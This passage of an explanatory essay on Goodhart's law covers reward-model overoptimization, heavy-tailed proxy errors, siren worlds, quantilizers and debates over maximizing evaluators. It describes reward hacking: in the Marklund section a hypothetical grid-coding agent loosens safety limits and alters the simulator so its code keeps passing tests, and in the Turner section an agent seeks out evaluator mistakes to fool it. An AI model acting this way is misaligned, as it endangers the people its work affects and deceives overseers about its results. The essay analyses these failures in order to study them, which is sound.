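| Regressional | selecting for a high score also selects for noise | the optimizer's curse |
| Extremal | selection reaches cases where the old relationship no longer holds | Atari agents searching unfamiliar states |
| Causal | an action changes the measure without changing the goal | giving up pawns to hide the loss of a knight |
| Adversarial | someone with other goals exploits the measure | the cyclic attack on KataGo |

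*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the regressional type with a basketball team that picks players by height alone. The tallest candidates will be good on average, but not as good as their height suggests. This type is the easiest to correct with Bayes' rule. The extremal type is harder to foresee because the measure may work well until optimization is strong enough to leave the familiar range.

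The match is loosest for the causal case. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a teacher changes students' grades, which raises the measure without teaching them anything. The chess program's pawn sacrifices similarly improve the score at the search depth without saving the knight, but they also make the position worse.

Some search failures don't match anything in the list. The pathologies in Nau's trees and in Nguyen and Ramanujan's games come largely from the backup rule, so we can learn little about proxies from them.

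### Optimizing against a reward model

The best measurements of Goodhart's law in machine learning come from reward models. Developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a reward model to predict these preferences, and then train a language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Measuring when this training goes too far would require a great many human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on comparisons labeled by the gold model.

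One way to optimize against a proxy is best-of-*n* sampling, in which a language model writes $n$ answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence between these selected answers and the model's ordinary ones is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This is 0.6 for 4 answers, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score changes by

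$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The gold score rises, peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then falls. They chose the formula using data up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the decline was gentler.

The formula implies that the gold score returns to its starting level at four times the KL divergence of the peak. If the peak is at 100 answers, that takes about 5 million answers, so with best-of-*n* sampling the gold score falls slowly past the peak as the number of answers grows.

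The curve for reinforcement learning is similar, with $\log d$ in place of the second $d$, but it takes more KL divergence to produce both the gain and the decline. KL divergence is therefore a poor scale for comparing optimization pressure across methods, and comparing visits in a tree search with training steps requires the same caution.

Independent normal noise, as in the earlier example, cannot produce a peak. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal effects. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

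Later work supports the general shape of their 2022 results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgments used as the ground truth.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the amount of preference data limits the gain. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ the allowed KL divergence and $p$ the share of answers relevant to a given prompt, then no method can gain more on average than

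$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

More optimization stops helping once $K$ exceeds the second term, which grows very slowly with more data. With $p = 1$, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data only 37%.

They tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-*n* sampling reached with up to 8,192 answers. This maximum grew closely in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, although $\ln M$ fit almost as well. Aouad and colleagues conclude that reward optimization resembles choosing among independent normal draws using noisy comparisons. That is close to the simplest case of the optimizer's curse, but they tested only the height of the peak, not the decline after it.

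### Why very large errors matter

The decline can be much steeper if a few errors are enormous. Suppose true values are standard normal and the evaluator scores every option exactly, except for one in a thousand, to which a bug gives a huge score of unpredictable size regardless of its true value. The program picks the option with the highest score.

| Options | Average true value without bugs | Average true value with bugs |
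|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.00 |

The bugs hardly matter when the program has up to a hundred options. When it has ten thousand, it almost always picks one with a bug and does no better than choosing at random.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They write the proxy score as the true value plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of large values falls more slowly than any exponential, and light-tailed otherwise. Developers often limit optimization by penalizing KL divergence from a base policy, the model's behavior before optimization. If the true value has no upper limit and the error is light-tailed and independent of it, weakening this penalty raises the true value without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any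 average proxy score while staying arbitrarily close to the base policy and having no higher true value.

This happens because a policy can exploit rare, extreme scores with little KL divergence. The table shows how much divergence a policy needs to raise the average proxy score by about 1 using only such scores. In the heavy-tailed case, the chance of a score above $x$ is $1/x^2$.

| Error | Score exploited | How often the policy must get it | KL divergence |
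|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-tailed | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.006 |
| Heavy-tailed | 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.00001 |
| Normal | 10 | 10% | 5 |
| Normal | 20 | 5% | 10 |

With heavy-tailed errors, a more extreme score incurs a smaller penalty, so the penalty gives almost no protection. The penalty for a more extreme score is larger when errors are normal, and slightly favoring many fairly good answers then incurs a far smaller penalty, about 0.5.

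El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the error distribution determines which form applies. Kwa and colleagues' result is closer to the weak form because the true value ends up at the level of the base policy and not below it, though this is still a large loss compared with a well-optimized policy.

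Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in two openly available reward models. They also searched for texts that one of the models would overrate. Using the best text they found in 1% of answers would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. But they doubt that errors are independent of true value in practice, and any guarantee from light tails depends on that independence.

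Chess and Go networks avoid the heavy-tailed case because no position can score higher than a guaranteed win. This limit stops one extreme score from outweighing everything else, but it doesn't prevent every serious error. KataGo, for example, has estimated a 99% chance of winning in lost positions. Value functions for robots often have no such limit, so they can produce overestimates as large as TD-MPC2's.

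### Siren worlds

In 2014, the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong applied the worry about search to an AI that looks through possible futures for the one people would rate highest. People could check only a small part of each future. A siren world is a future that someone has designed to pass those checks while hiding something terrible.

The argument holds even if no one designs such futures, because a complete search will find them if they are possible. It will also find what Armstrong calls marketing worlds, which score highly because everything in them serves to impress an inspector. In a future that is merely good, some resources go to things no inspector notices, so it will probably score lower.

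Critics objected that bad futures with high scores could exist without outnumbering good ones near the top. This objection is fair, and it corresponds to condition B, which concerns how many poor options outscore good ones. Armstrong's argument requires seeming good and being good to conflict strongly at the very top of the ranking.

He proposes searching less. Suppose one future in $10^{100}$ is acceptable and one in $10^{120}$ is a siren world. A random search of $10^{110}$ futures would almost certainly find an acceptable future and no siren worlds. A program could also stop at the first acceptable future, or consider only the about 33 million futures that result from 25 important yes-or-no decisions. But nobody knows the real proportions, and the range of safe search sizes could be narrow or nonexistent.

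### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a more precise way to limit optimization, called a quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution of actions, such as what people normally do, ranks them by the proxy, and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$ (the top tenth if $q = 10\%$).

In the example with one bug per thousand options, the results are as follows.

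| Fraction q | Share of choices with the bug | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no selection) | 0.1% | 0.00 |
| 10% | 1% | 1.74 |
| 1% | 10% | 2.43 |
| 0.2% | 50% | 1.68 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 0.00 |

A quantilizer can make any action at most $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so its expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that of the base distribution. This holds even if the proxy is completely wrong about which actions are harmful. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the announcement of Taylor's proposal, gives the example of a program whose objective is to make money on the stock market, with no penalty for causing a crash. If one in a million ordinary trading plans would cause a crash, a quantilizer with $q = 1\%$ has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one.

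Best-of-*n* sampling has a similar guarantee, since it makes no answer more than $n$ times as likely as it is in a single sample. In the same example, the best of a hundred options has the bug 9.5% of the time. This helps explain why moderate best-of-*n* sampling is fairly safe in practice. AlphaZero's policy prior also keeps a search near familiar moves, but this effect weakens as visits accumulate, unlike a quantilizer's fixed limit.

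The guarantee is weak for long plans. If a program picks each of ten actions separately from the top 10%, it can make a particular sequence ten billion times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Applying the limit to whole plans avoids this but requires a base distribution of whole plans. The limit is also useless if the base distribution often includes disasters. According to a comment on a newsletter from Forethought, how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

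### Should a program maximize an evaluator at all?

Alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that developers should not build agents whose goal is to find whatever an evaluator rates highest. Suppose developers want an AI to make diamonds, and an evaluator estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce. An agent that wants high ratings gains as much from fooling the evaluator as from producing diamonds. A capable agent with enough plans to consider would therefore look for the evaluator's mistakes. A more intelligent evaluator may not help, because the agent can adapt its plans to the evaluator's weaknesses.

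Turner's alternative is an agent that cares about diamonds directly. Such an agent may misjudge a plan, but it has no reason to seek out misjudgments and would reject a plan it recognized as a trick. Turner objects only to an agent that pursues the evaluator's ratings as its goal, not to using an evaluator during training.

Critics reply that training can also instill the wrong values. If it sometimes rewarded pictures of diamonds by mistake, the agent might care about pictures and pursue them just as hard. Considering only three plans does not rule out the problem either, because something had to select those three from all the possible ones. They add that an imperfect evaluator is enough if the agent cannot find its errors.

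Turner answers that small flaws in an agent's values do much less damage than small flaws in an evaluator, because nothing is searching for the cases where the values go wrong. The critics doubt this because an agent that decides how impure a diamond can be, so that it can make more of them, is also testing the limits of its concept of a diamond.

AlphaZero gives the critics some support, because it plays extremely well even though it selects moves by their ratings and its value network makes mistakes. The attack on KataGo supports Turner's concern about capable optimizers, because the adversary found a serious error that self-play had not removed. Neither case resembles an agent that understands its evaluator and can plan to deceive it. Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for models that can manipulate a proxy deliberately.

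### A wrong estimate and a wrong goal

The first premise of the comparison leaves out the fact that the rules of Go define winning exactly, whereas a proxy objective can be wrong about what people want. KataGo's value network sometimes misjudges who will win, but once its opponent captures the ring, the result of the game exposes the mistake, and training on such games can reduce it. If a proxy is wrong about what people want, even a perfect estimate of it does not correct the error.

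A reward model can predict people's preferences badly, and those preferences can also differ from what people want. Suppose that people want correct answers but tend to prefer confident ones. A reward model trained on few comparisons will predict their preferences badly. More data will fix this, but the model will also learn the preference for confidence more accurately.

Gao and colleagues' experiment measures only the first error, because the gold model's scores are correct by definition. They name the gap between people's labels and what people intend as its main limitation, and mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball. Their curves are good evidence that reward models fail under optimization much as value functions do, but they do not show what happens when the gold standard is itself wrong.

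The second premise also holds only in part. Best-of-*n* sampling simply picks the answer with the highest score, so each extra answer is another chance to select an error. A deeper tree search also gains information that can correct the score. If the goal is wrong, however, looking further ahead doesn't correct it and just makes the search better at reaching outcomes that score well.

Kwa and colleagues cite a program that learned to play a racing game and got a high score without finishing the course. More search or a more accurate value function would have raised that score further. Anyone watching could easily tell that something was wrong, but finding errors this way requires someone who can recognize a bad result.

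Human judgment can be unreliable even in a game. Segan and colleagues asked nine highly ranked *Heroes of the Storm* players to judge drafts. When comparing pairs of drafts made by programs, the players agreed with the statistical models half the time, as they would by guessing. With real games, they picked the winner 60% of the time at the lowest skill level and did no better than chance at higher levels. The researchers could use match results instead, but no such result exists for whether an essay is wise or a policy is good for people in the long run.

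A wrong goal can also produce reassuring results for a long time. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, imagine a coding agent that runs the software for a power grid and is rewarded for reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It also changes the simulator so its code keeps passing the tests. Outages become less frequent, but the risk of a major blackout rises.

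Marklund and colleagues prove that under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed goal of this kind causes a catastrophe unless the goal contains a very large amount of information about what people want. Random behavior is safe in their model because causing a catastrophe takes skill. They also prove that some goals with only a little information lead to better results than doing nothing if a penalty keeps the agent close to harmless behavior. This result resembles the peak in the reward-model curves.

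How much information a safe goal needs depends on how rare safe outcomes are and how likely it is that a capable agent can bring about any particular outcome. Nobody can measure either quantity well. Suppose that performance has to reach 0.5, that optimizing an unrelated goal gives about 0.01, and that there is a one-in-a-million chance that an agent can achieve any given outcome. The formula gives a minimum of 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes, which is easy to provide. Marklund and colleagues think the figure could be millions of terabytes, because each outcome is a long history of events and a goal has to cover a huge number of outcomes. Their main theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. People's preferences are more regular than that, but a version of the theorem that allows similar outcomes to share a value gives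 much the same result.

Success in chess and Go shows that strong search can work with a flawed estimate of the right goal when the rules are known exactly and actual game results are frequently available. Those programs have always had the correct goal, so their success is not evidence that strong optimization is safe when the goal itself is wrong.
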